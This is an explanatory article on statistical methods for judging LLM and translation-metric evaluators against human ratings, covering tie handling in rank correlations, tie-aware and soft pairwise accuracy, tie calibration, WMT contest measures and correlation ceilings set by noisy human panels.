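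The second judge falls short of 1 on ρ and τ-b because it separates items that the humans tied. The loss is small here but can be large when most human scores are identical. If a judge never ties and makes no errors, its τ-b equals the square root of the share of pairs that the humans separate. That share is about a quarter for the experts' median fluency scores in SummEval, so the highest possible values for such a judge are about 0.5 for τ-b and 0.6 for ρ. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* gives τ-b values of 0.25 and 0.30 for unrounded fluency scores, roughly half of what was attainable. The two models' ordering therefore looks mediocre, but not as poor as it would if the highest possible value were 1.

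"Kendall's τ" without further detail usually means τ-b. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes τ-b by default and offers τ-c as an option. Machine translation research is an exception. Deutsch and colleagues list four versions that the field's yearly metrics contest used between 2010 and 2022. The 2013 version has the same formula as gamma. Another, used in 2010–2012 and 2017–2020, counted a metric's tie as an error whenever the human scores differed.

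Under that last version, two metrics that often gave tied scores, MaTESe and GEMBA-GPT-3.5, got coefficients of −0.46 and −0.34 on English–German translations. When Deutsch and colleagues split the ties at random, both coefficients rose to about 0.15, even though the random splits added no information about quality. Random splitting does not inflate ρ or τ-b in this way. Splitting the ten-item judge's nine 4s at random would lower its ρ from 0.47 to 0.25 on average, and its τ-b from 0.43 to 0.19.

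### When there is no coefficient at all

Like Pearson's *r*, the coefficients ρ, τ-b, τ-c and gamma are undefined if either the automated or the human ratings are all the same, while τ-a is 0. This is rare across a whole dataset but common in small groups. Many researchers calculate one coefficient for each source text, over perhaps 15 outputs, and average the results. In practice, their software leaves out the groups without a coefficient.

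Dropping groups can raise the average. Suppose a judge's coefficients on four articles are 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, which average 0.25. If the judge instead gave the same score to every summary of the last two articles, those articles would drop out and the average would rise to 0.55, even though the judge had failed to distinguish between their summaries.

Deutsch and colleagues showed in 2023 that this happens with real data. They sorted the decimal scores from Metric-X, a translation metric, into a small number of equal-width bands. Similar translations tied, τ-b became undefined for many groups, and the average τ-b over the remaining groups rose substantially.

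The effect had also distorted a comparison between contest entries. On English–German translations, MaTESe had a higher average τ-b (0.281) than Metric-X (0.270), but MaTESe's average covered 773 source segments (roughly, sentences) and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 segments where both had a coefficient, Metric-X had the higher average, 0.296.

Counting undefined groups as 0 would close the loophole, but Deutsch and colleagues point out that it would penalise a metric for giving equal scores to translations that human raters scored equally. At a minimum, researchers should report how many groups they dropped and compare judges on the same groups.

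### Getting finer scores from a judge

Asking a judge for scores from 0 to 100 to reduce ties may still leave many of them, because the model may use only a few of the available values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on this scale. It used only about 20 different values and tied 66.5% of the pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores.

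GPT-5 could often pick the better of two responses it had scored equally. Landesberg also had it compare responses directly, two at a time, including 3,662 pairs that had tied on GPT-5's scores but not on the reference scores. GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. However, direct comparison takes more calls to the model, and it did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget.

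Another way to get finer scores is to use the probabilities behind the rating. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the written score is often the most likely one. Liu and colleagues instead multiplied each score by its probability and added the results. In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a judge that puts 60% on a score of 30 and 40% on a score of 40 gives a weighted score of 34.

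*TrustJudge* (2025) explains that taking only a judge's most likely score loses information. Suppose a judge puts 60% on a 4 for each of two stories, with the other 40% on a 5 for one and on a 3 for the other. The most likely score is 4 for both, but their weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the weighted average more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases across two benchmarks. Rounding the average to a whole number would bring back most of the ties.

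When the probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can ask for the rating several times with some randomness and average the answers. Gao and colleagues tried this and wider scales. The table shows their results for GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over their datasets. The correlations are between the judge's scores and the human scores for outputs of the same system.

| Scale and method | Pairs tied | Average correlation |
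|---|---|---|
| 1–5, one rating | 45% | 0.31 |
| 1–10, one rating | 28% | 0.34 |
| 0–100, one rating | 22% | 0.35 |
| 1–5, average of ten ratings | 18% | 0.36 |
| 0–100, average of ten ratings | 2% | 0.39 |

Going from the coarsest scores to the finest removed nearly all the ties but raised the correlation by only 0.08.

### Which coefficients depend on how fine the scores are

Gao and colleagues also tested how score granularity, the number of different values a score can take, affects different coefficients. They used two of their six datasets. The panel means in SummEval can take 13 values, and the human scores in a set of Chinese–English news translations can take 251. Three OpenAI models rated each output up to ten times. A single rating from 1 to 5 can take five values, and the average of ten such ratings can take 41.

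Gao and colleagues expected the correlation to rise as the judge's scores became finer, at least until they were as fine as the human ones. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients did rise when calculated on individual outputs, but τ-b hardly changed, and neither did any coefficient calculated on system averages. The coefficients for system averages hardly changed because an average over 100 or more outputs is already finely graded. τ-b may be stable because splitting a tie enlarges its denominator as well as its net count, so it rises only if the judge orders the newly separated pairs well enough.

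The test on real data cannot fully isolate the effect of granularity, because averaging ten ratings also removes some of the randomness in each one. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a simulation that varied the number of possible values while keeping the underlying relation between judge and humans fixed, and they found much the same pattern.

A difference in ρ between two judges may come partly from their settings. If one judge gave a single rating from 1 to 5 and the other averaged ten, the second has an advantage that is only weak evidence about which model is better at judging. The advantage still matters to anyone who plans to use the averaged scores, but a comparison of the models themselves should use the same scale and number of ratings for both.

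### Whether human ties are real

Finer scores from the judge don't remove ties in the human ratings, and researchers disagree about what those ties mean. Deutsch and colleagues argue that many are genuine. Their human scores come from professional translators who mark each error in a translation and grade its severity, so a translation without errors scores 0. For English–German, 53% of the pairs tied, and in three-quarters of those ties both translations were free of errors. Discarding such pairs would remove evidence about whether a metric can recognise two equally good translations.

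Gao and colleagues reply that this reasoning may not carry over to coarser ratings. A rater who thinks one story is slightly better than another may still give both a 4, because the form has no score between 4 and 5. The tie then means only that the difference was too small for the scale.

Both positions are reasonable for the data they describe, but equal error counts do not always mean equal quality. Two translations with no errors are plausibly equal, at least in accuracy and grammar. Two translations with one serious error each get the same total even if one error is a wrong dosage and the other a wrong street name. Panel means can also differ between items of equal quality. With three raters, means of 4.00 and 3.67 differ only because one person gave one point less, which may be an accident.

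How one should score a judge depends on why the human ratings are tied. Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy measure that gives credit for reproducing human ties, and a procedure called tie calibration that treats very small differences in a metric's scores as ties. This is fair if the human ties are real. If they come from a coarse scale, the measure penalises a judge for scoring two items differently when the raters also saw a difference but could not record it. A research team can check by showing raters a sample of tied pairs and asking which item is better. If the raters mostly choose the same item, the scale was too coarse to record the difference.

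## Accuracy of ordering: how often the judge picks the better item

Pairwise accuracy measures how often an automated judge picks the better of two items, such as two drafts an editor is choosing between. It is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the human panel. When there are ties, correct answers can be counted in more than one way, and the choice can change which of two judges scores higher.

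### Counting tied pairs

One way to compute pairwise accuracy is to leave out every pair that the human raters tied. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for translation metrics. Under its formula, a metric gets no credit for a tie when the humans preferred one of the two translations.

The measure that Deutsch and colleagues proposed keeps all the pairs and counts a reproduced human tie as correct:

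*tie-aware accuracy* = (pairs in the same order + pairs that both sides tie) ÷ all pairs

They illustrate it with six translations that have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One imaginary metric, the swapping judge, correctly ties the four equal translations but reverses the order of the other two. Another, the separating judge, gives each translation a different score.

| | Swapping judge | Separating judge |
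|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Pairs in the humans' order | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Human ties matched | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| τ-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy without human ties | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 0.93 | 0.60 |

τ-b hardly distinguishes the two judges, and the two kinds of accuracy favour different ones. The separating judge's 0.60 is fair if the four zeros are real ties, but not if they come from a coarse scale.

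Tie-aware accuracy penalizes judges that give many items the same score. The judge in the previous section that gave nine items a 4 and one a 5 put 8 pairs in the humans' order and shared 5 of their ties, so its accuracy is 13 ÷ 45, or 29%. Random scores without ties would, on average, correctly order half of the 39 pairs that the humans separated, for an accuracy of 43%. The judge scores below random even though it never reverses a pair, because the formula gives no more credit for tying a pair that the humans separated than for reversing it. For an editor who can send tied pairs to a colleague, a reversed pair is much worse.

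### The judge that calls every pair equal

A judge that gives every item the same score matches all the human ties, so its tie-aware accuracy equals the share of pairs that the humans tied. In Deutsch and colleagues' English–German data, where 53% of pairs tied, this constant judge scored 0.534, and the best metric, Metric-X, scored only 0.605. Readers need both scores to interpret other accuracies on these data. An accuracy of 0.58, for example, is about two-thirds of the way from the constant judge's score to Metric-X's.

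The tie-aware accuracy of a constant judge, which gives every item the same score, varies between datasets. For English–German translations from the 2024 contest, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports 0.429 for metrics that gave all translations of a segment the same score. BLEU, an old metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, reached 0.431, and the best metric reached 0.542. Reports of tie-aware accuracy should therefore include the constant judge's score on the same data.

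Deutsch and colleagues suggest looking separately at how well a metric recognises ties and how well it orders the other pairs. They use precision, the share of a metric's verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of the human verdicts that it reproduces:

- tie precision: of the pairs that the judge ties, the share that the humans also tied
- tie recall: of the pairs that the humans tied, the share that the judge also ties
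- order precision: of the pairs that the judge separates, the share that it puts in the humans' order
- order recall: of the pairs that the humans separated, the share that the judge puts in the same order

| Judge | Tie precision | Tie recall | Order precision | Order recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six items, swapping | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Six items, separating | – | 0/6 = 0.00 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 9/9 = 1.00 |
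| Six items, all equal | 6/15 = 0.40 | 6/6 = 1.00 | – | 0/9 = 0.00 |
| Ten items, nine 4s and a 5 | 5/36 = 0.14 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/39 = 0.21 |

An order recall of 0 identifies the constant judge. The bottom row also gives a fairer picture of the judge with 29% accuracy. That judge is nearly always right when it prefers an item, but it does so in only 9 of the 45 pairs.

Real metrics can also predict ties and orderings unequally well. Deutsch and colleagues scored COMET-22, a metric trained on human ratings, separately on ties and orderings, combining precision and recall into one score for each. The score for ties was much higher at almost every setting they tried. They suspect this is because so many translations had no errors.

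### Tie calibration

Metrics that give decimal scores almost never produce exact ties. Metric-X tied 0.7% of the English–German pairs and COMET-22 tied 1.3%, compared with 69.6% for GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks a language model for a score. When humans tie 53% of pairs, a metric that never ties can be at most 47% accurate, even if it orders every other pair correctly, which makes it less accurate than the constant judge.

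Deutsch and colleagues' remedy, tie calibration, counts a pair as tied when the difference between the metric's two scores is at or below a threshold. It tests every pair's score difference as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

In this constructed example, the human scores for items A to F are again 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and a judge scores them 10, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 100.

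| Largest difference counted as a tie | Human ties matched | Pairs in the humans' order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 67% |
| 15 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 80% |
| 30 | 5 | 7 | 80% |
| 35 | 6 | 7 | 87% |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 80% |
| 90 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

The procedure gives 35. The judge now matches all six human ties but loses two correct orderings, because it no longer separates E from C or D.

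A threshold decides individual pairs but does not produce a ranking. In the example, A ties with D and D ties with E, yet E beats A. The method also assumes that a given score difference means the same thing everywhere on the judge's scale. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative differences instead and found little change.

### Fitting and testing on the same data

The 87% in the example is the best of many results on the same 15 pairs, so it probably overstates how well a threshold of 35 would work on new items. The risk is greatest in small studies. With more than 100,000 pairs, as in Deutsch and colleagues' data, fitting a single threshold can raise the accuracy only slightly by chance.

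Even then, the threshold may not suit other data. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with BLEURT-20, another trained metric, by swapping the thresholds fitted to the 2021 and 2022 contests. For English–German, the thresholds differed by 0.03 and the accuracy changed by about 2%. BLEURT's accuracy was 0.568, so the change was about 0.011, about the same as the gap between first and second place in the 2022 comparison. For Chinese–English, the thresholds did not transfer. Deutsch and colleagues think this is because humans tied 23% of pairs in 2021 but 41% in 2022.

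One defense of fitting the threshold and reporting accuracy on the same data is that every metric gets the same help, so the comparison is fair. This is reasonable for ranking metrics on one test set, but it does not justify telling users that a judge will be right on 87% of their pairs. To support that claim, a research team should choose the threshold on some items and measure accuracy on the rest.

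Calibration also hides very bad metrics. One candidate threshold is always wide enough to tie every pair, so a calibrated accuracy can't fall below the constant judge's. REUSE, a metric in the 2022 data, had a τ-b of −0.074, so it ordered translations slightly worse than chance. Its calibrated accuracy was 0.534, the same as the constant judge's to three decimals.

Tie calibration may also not help all judges equally, since a judge with only a few possible scores has only a few thresholds to try, while decimal scores allow a cut almost anywhere. Shayegh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Perrella and co-authors as evidence that tie calibration is unreliable, and they use accuracy only for ranking whole systems, where ties are rare.

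Dilanni and Deutsch (Deutsch co-wrote the original proposal) raise a different objection, that tie-aware accuracy ignores the size of a difference. Reversing two nearly equal translations counts the same as preferring a disastrous one to a perfect one. They tested the measure with a metric that uses only the translation, without the source text or a reference, so it can detect clumsy writing but can't check whether the meaning is right. Calibrated accuracy ranked this metric sixth of 26 on the 2024 English–German data. On the 2023 data, Dilanni and Deutsch entered two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics, and these ranked only fifth and eighth.

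Their alternative is Pairwise Difference Pearson, or PDP. For each pair of translations of the same segment, it takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores. It then pools these differences across all segments and calculates Pearson's *r* between the two sets. Under PDP, the metric whose only input was the translation fell to 16th, and the human ratings came first and second.

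These results favour PDP if one assumes, as Dilanni and Deutsch do, that human raters should score higher than automatic metrics. But PDP, like Pearson's *r*, is sensitive to outliers, and when there are ties it can rank judges in the opposite order from tie-aware accuracy. With only one group of items, PDP equals Pearson's *r*, so in the six-translation example it gives the separating judge 0.83 and the swapping judge 0.71. Tie-aware accuracy gave them 0.60 and 0.93.

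### Keeping only the clear differences

Another way to handle doubtful pairs is to count only those on which the human ratings clearly differ. Deutsch and colleagues mention that the translation contest used to do this with crowdsourced ratings, because small differences in those ratings were unreliable. The reason is sound, but the restriction also removes the pairs that are hardest for the judge.

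The effect is easy to calculate for normally distributed scores. If a judge's scores have a Pearson correlation of *r* with the panel means, and two items are *d* standard deviations apart in panel mean, the probability that the judge picks the better one is

Φ(*r* × *d* ÷ √(2(1 − *r*²)))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 50% for two items with almost equal means, 66% for items one standard deviation apart and 79% for items two apart. Averaging over all the pairs that remain gives these accuracies:

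| Pearson's *r* | All pairs | More than 1 standard deviation apart (48% of pairs) | More than 2 apart (16% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 76% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 88% | 96% |

The same judge can therefore have an accuracy of 67% or 85%, depending on which pairs the researchers keep. Dropping close pairs raises accuracy if the judge is wrong more often on those pairs than on the rest, as any useful judge is. If accuracy falls, the judge is failing on obvious cases, and the researchers should look at those first.

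This makes accuracies from different studies hard to compare. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 36 experts rate texts written by language models, then paired the texts. A GPT-5.2 judge picked the text the experts had rated higher in 88–92% of pairs, depending on the writing task. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, gives an accuracy of only 59.9% for the team's judge. That test took three translations of each of 217 source texts and used all 651 possible pairs, including pairs of nearly equal quality.

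The lower figure compares well with human performance. Ten professional annotators averaged 54.7% on the same test, and only three beat the judge. The answer key somewhat favoured the annotators, because translation experts had made it by revising and averaging the annotators' own scores.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. When Feng and colleagues removed the professionally written reference text from the judge's instructions, its accuracy fell to 56–72%. This is strong evidence that the judge depended on the reference, however difficult the pairs were.

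### Soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems

Researchers often want to know which of two systems is better, rather than which of two texts. They average each system's scores and count the pairs of systems that the judge ranks in the same order as humans do. Exact ties between averages are rare, but near-ties are common, and a different sample of texts might reverse their order. Plain accuracy gives these near-ties the same weight as pairs with an obvious winner.

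Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy to deal with this. It compares how confident the human scores and the metric's scores are that one system is better:

*soft pairwise accuracy* = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |*p* from human scores − *p* from metric scores|)

Each *p* comes from a permutation test. A program goes through all the segments, randomly swapping or keeping the two systems' scores on each one, and then recalculates the difference between their averages. It repeats this 1,000 times. *p* is the share of repetitions in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real lead. A *p* near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, and a *p* near 1 that the second is. At 0.5, the scores favour neither.

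Here is a constructed example with three systems.

| Pair | *p*, human scores | *p*, metric scores | Plain accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.81 |
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.78 |
| B and C | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The metric picks the wrong winner between B and C, but their human scores are nearly equal, so the mistake adds almost nothing to its penalty. The pairs with A add more, because the metric picks the right winner with too little confidence.

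Soft accuracy also distinguishes better between metrics. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so plain accuracy can take only 92 values, and most metrics fall in a narrow part of that range. On the 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct plain accuracies, and five metrics had the same one. Their soft accuracies were all different. Across six datasets from 2022 and 2023, Thompson and colleagues found that soft accuracy produced 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics on average.

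Finding more significant differences between metrics is useful only if the differences are real, and there is no true ranking of metrics to check them against. Thompson and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the differences are real. When they left out some of the systems, the ranking of metrics changed less under soft accuracy than under plain accuracy.

The formula lowers a metric's score when its confidence is higher than that of the human scores, even if it picks the right winner. Confidence in the human scores depends partly on how many texts people rated, so a precise metric could lose credit for detecting a real difference that a small human sample missed.

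Both versions still depend on which systems take part. Shayegh and colleagues split the human scores for five contest datasets into adequacy (whether a translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally). Adequacy alone put 96% of system pairs in the same order as the full human scores, and fluency alone 76%. They then built artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, and the figures changed to 62% for adequacy and 82% for fluency. A metric that checks only meaning would therefore appear much more accurate on the original systems than on the artificial ones.

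### The measures in the 2025 and 2026 translation contests

The Conference on Machine Translation adopted soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems in 2024 and kept it in 2025. For single segments, it used tie-calibrated accuracy in both years, comparing only translations of the same source text. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on segments. Tie calibration may explain part of this difference, because language models tend to give coarse scores.

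According to *Hy-MT3*, the 2026 contest kept soft accuracy for systems but replaced calibrated accuracy with PDP for segments. The contest ranks entries by the average of the two measures. *Hy-MT3* gives results for eight translation directions.

| Metric | PDP, segments | Soft accuracy, systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric (Tencent's judge, tested after the contest) | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |
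| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |

The best language-model judges now lead on segments as well. The measure, the languages and the models all changed between the two contests, so this can't be attributed to the new measure alone. Ranking systems is also much easier than judging segments. chrF only counts character sequences shared with a reference translation, yet its soft accuracy is within 0.034 of the best, while its PDP is 0.143 below the best.

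The 2026 contest also has a task for recognising error-free translations, a common source of human ties. According to the contest's website, WMT26 (2026), the task is scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's *r* for two sets of yes-or-no labels. A metric that calls every translation error-free gets no credit. Teams that enter a scoring metric have to supply the threshold for "error-free" when they submit, about a month before WMT26 expected the human ratings to be complete. Unlike in tie calibration, nobody can fit the threshold to the ratings that will test it.

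## How noise in human ratings limits the correlation

The measures described so far count every departure from the human ratings as the judge's error. But if three other people rated the same stories, their averages would differ somewhat from the first panel's. No judge can predict these chance differences, so even one that scored each story's quality exactly would have a correlation below 1. The highest correlation that can be expected from a perfect judge is called the correlation ceiling.

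### Where the ceiling comes from

Suppose that each item has a true quality, meaning the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. Then, for any actual panel,

panel mean = true quality + noise

The noise comes from slips of attention, differences in taste and the accident of who was on the panel. Assume that it averages zero for every item. The variance of the panel means (their standard deviation squared) is then the variance of true quality plus the variance of the noise. Reliability is the part that would recur with new raters:

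*reliability* = variance of true quality ÷ variance of panel means

A perfect judge's scores are the true qualities. The noise adds nothing to the average product in Pearson's *r*, because it is positive as often as negative whatever the item's quality, so only the variance of true quality remains. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

*ceiling* = variance of true quality ÷ (SD of true quality × SD of panel means) = √*reliability*

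"True quality" here means only the average opinion of people like the raters. If they all overrate long stories, an automated judge that matches true quality perfectly will overrate them too.

### What more raters add

Averaging *k* raters divides the variance of the noise by *k* and leaves the variance of true quality alone. The Spearman–Brown formula follows from this. If *r* is the reliability of a single rater, then

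*reliability of k raters* = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In a constructed example, a single rater has a reliability of 0.30, so 30% of the variance in the ratings is true quality and 70% is noise. With three raters, the formula gives a reliability of 0.90 ÷ 1.60 = 0.56, so the ceiling on the correlation is √0.56, or 0.75. The table extends the example to other panel sizes. Its last column shows the results for an imperfect judge whose scores correlate 0.47 with true quality.

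| Raters | Reliability | Ceiling | Pairs a perfect judge puts in the panel's order | Imperfect judge's correlation with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 68% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 77% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 86% | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.44 |

The imperfect judge looks much better with twenty raters than with one, though its scores are the same in every row. With three raters, even a perfect judge would disagree with the panel on nearly a quarter of pairs. The pair percentages assume normally distributed scores.

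In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), three people rated each of 60 one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts. The reliability of a single rating was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for nuance. For the average of three ratings, it was 0.782 and 0.744, exactly as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. These figures may be slightly too high because the coefficient used ignores differences in strictness between raters. The three raters came from a pool of four and changed from item to item, so a strict rater lowered some averages and not others.

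### Correcting a correlation for noise

Spearman published a correction for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by noisy measurement, in 1904. When only the human ratings are corrected, it is

*corrected correlation* = *observed correlation* ÷ √*reliability*

In the example with three raters, dividing the observed correlation of 0.35 by 0.75 gives 0.47, which estimates the correlation the judge would have with an unlimited panel of similar raters. For normally distributed scores, this correction raises the estimated share of pairs that the judge orders correctly from 61% to 65%. Noise therefore accounts for part of the weak result, but most of the gap between this judge and a perfect one remains.

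Noise in human ratings sometimes does almost nothing to explain a weak correlation. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* agreed unusually well, with an average pairwise Pearson correlation of 0.967. The reliability of their mean rating was 0.996, which puts the ceiling on the correlation at 0.998, so noise cannot explain why the two small models reached only 0.26 and 0.30.

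*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language-model judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation, and these averages have very low reliability. The paper splits the raters at random into two halves, correlates the halves' averages, and uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full panel. Over 200 splits, the median correlation between halves was 0.049, which gives a reliability of 0.093 for the full panel. That limits a judge's correlation with the human averages to about 0.30, so a judge with a correlation of 0.25 would be close to the maximum.

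The ceiling is uncertain, however. The reported interval for the split-half correlation is 0.010 to 0.087, which corresponds to ceilings between 0.14 and 0.40. The paper sensibly presents its ceiling of 0.30 as context that depends on assumptions. The averages also mix noise from the raters with noise from the choice of tasks within each occupation.

Differences in the reliability of human ratings can make an automated judge look better at one quality than at another. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained raters score 5,364 model answers on six qualities. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.47 for completeness and helpfulness but only 0.14 for logical robustness. Language-model judges correlated better with the humans on the qualities where the humans agreed more. Spiliopoulou and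 colleagues infer that the same qualities are hard for people and models.

The ceiling could also explain this difference. If we treat α as a rough estimate of single-rater reliability, the ceilings for three raters are 0.85 and 0.57, so a judge equally good at both qualities would still have a much lower correlation on logical robustness. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that skewed scores add to the effect. All three raters gave the same score for logical robustness 87% of the time, which left little variation to predict.

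### ρ-Perfect: unequal panels and unequal noise

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of raters and the same amount of noise. Both vary in many collections of ratings, where a popular film may have hundreds of ratings and an obscure one five, and where people agree about terrible recordings but not about mediocre ones. *RHO-PERFECT* (Cumlin, 2026) derives an estimate of the ceiling that allows for both kinds of variation.

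It starts from a perfect predictor, which gives every item its expected mean rating, and reaches the same result as before: the ceiling is the square root of the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the panel means. The variance of true quality is unobservable, but one can estimate it by subtraction. If an item has *m* ratings with variance *s*², the noise in its mean has a variance of about *s*²/*m*. Averaging this over the items gives the total to subtract:

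*ρ-Perfect* = √((*V* − *N*) ÷ *V*)

where *V* is the variance of the panel means and *N* is the average of *s*²/*m*.

A constructed example with three items shows the arithmetic.

| Item | Ratings | Mean | *s*² | *s*²/*m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The means have a variance of 1 (dividing by one less than the number of items) and *N* is 0.17, so ρ-Perfect is √0.83, or 0.91. Three items are far too few in practice, and Cumlin recommends at least 50, with at least three ratings each.

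Nobody can observe a perfect predictor, so Cumlin tested the estimate indirectly. If a second, similar panel rated the same items, the two panels' mean ratings would reflect the same true quality but different noise, so they should correlate at the square of ρ-Perfect. Cumlin found no public dataset that had been rated twice, so he split existing datasets in half, either by rater or by dividing each item's ratings. The table compares the square of ρ-Perfect, calculated from one half alone, with the correlation between the halves, averaged over ten random splits.

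| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item | By rater: predicted / actual | By rating: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 4,974 | 8 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| MovieLens (films) | 1,349 | 74 on average | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 20,100 | 18 on average | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.28 / 0.28 |
| MERP (emotional intensity of music) | 60 | 57 on average | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.50 |

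The predictions are close, which confirms the arithmetic for raters from the same pool but does not show that a panel recruited elsewhere would agree with the first panel.

SOMOS is the most striking case because its ceiling is low despite 18 ratings per clip. A correlation of 0.28 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.44 for the full panel and a ceiling of about 0.66. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.94 for BVCC, which has only eight ratings per clip. A judge with a correlation of 0.50 would reach three-quarters of the maximum on SOMOS but only about half on BVCC.

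Two common alternatives did worse in Cumlin's comparison. A standard reliability coefficient, ICC(2,*k*), gave 0.90 for MovieLens, where the halves correlated at 0.73, probably because it assumes that every film has the same number of ratings, and these had between 5 and 583. The other method correlates the average ratings from a random half of the raters with those from all the raters. It gave 0.72 for SOMOS, where the actual value was 0.30, because the noise in the half's averages is also in the full averages. If every item had the same number of ratings, pure noise would give about 0.71.

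### Bounds for speech, image and video tests

In telecommunications research, *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) derives essentially the same ceiling. It divides the average variance of the votes by the average number of votes per item, whereas ρ-Perfect divides each item's variance by that item's number of votes. The results are identical when every item has the same number of votes.

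They also derive a limit on accuracy in points. Even a perfect judge's squared error has an expected average of

*lowest expected squared error* = average variance of the votes ÷ number of votes

They calculated both bounds for 18 tests of speech, image or video quality on a five-point scale. In the noisiest test, with about 3.5 votes per file, the correlation ceiling was 0.86 and a perfect judge would typically be off by 0.51 points. In the most precise test, with 28 votes per file, the ceiling was 0.99 and the typical error was 0.12 points.

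These ceilings are much higher than the one for SOMOS. One reason may be that Pieper and Voran included only tests whose mean scores covered the whole scale from bad to excellent. The same noise lowers the correlation less when true quality varies more.

Many published datasets contain only mean scores, without the individual votes or their variance. For these, Pieper and Voran suggest either assuming a variance of 0.64, the average across their 18 tests, or estimating it from a model in which voters disagree most about files of middling quality and not at all about those at the ends of the scale. When they checked both methods on the 18 tests, the ceilings were off by at most 0.05 with the fixed variance and 0.02 with the model. For a set of speech clips from the 2022 contest that also used BVCC, the two methods give ceilings of 0.95 and 0.94, close to the 0.94 calculated above from Cumlin's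 split halves.

A real judge can exceed such a bound by luck, because the bound is an expected value, but should not do so consistently. The exception is a model trained on the same ratings used to test it, since it can memorise their noise.

### Sixteen managers and one judge

Researchers often compare an automated judge's correlation with human ratings to the agreement among the human raters themselves. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, 16 practising managers and a Claude model each rated AI-written advice on ten business decisions for four qualities: keeping to the stated constraints, soundness of the justification, actionability, and whether an experienced executive would agree with it. The model's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean ratings, while the average correlation across the 120 pairs of managers was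 only 0.158. The paper concludes that the model agrees with the experts' shared opinion more consistently than the experts agree with one another.

That is true, but the comparison is uneven. The judge was compared with the average of 16 people, in which much of the noise cancels, while each manager was compared with just one other manager, whose ratings were noisy. Even a perfect judge would have an expected correlation of only √0.158, or about 0.40, with a single manager.

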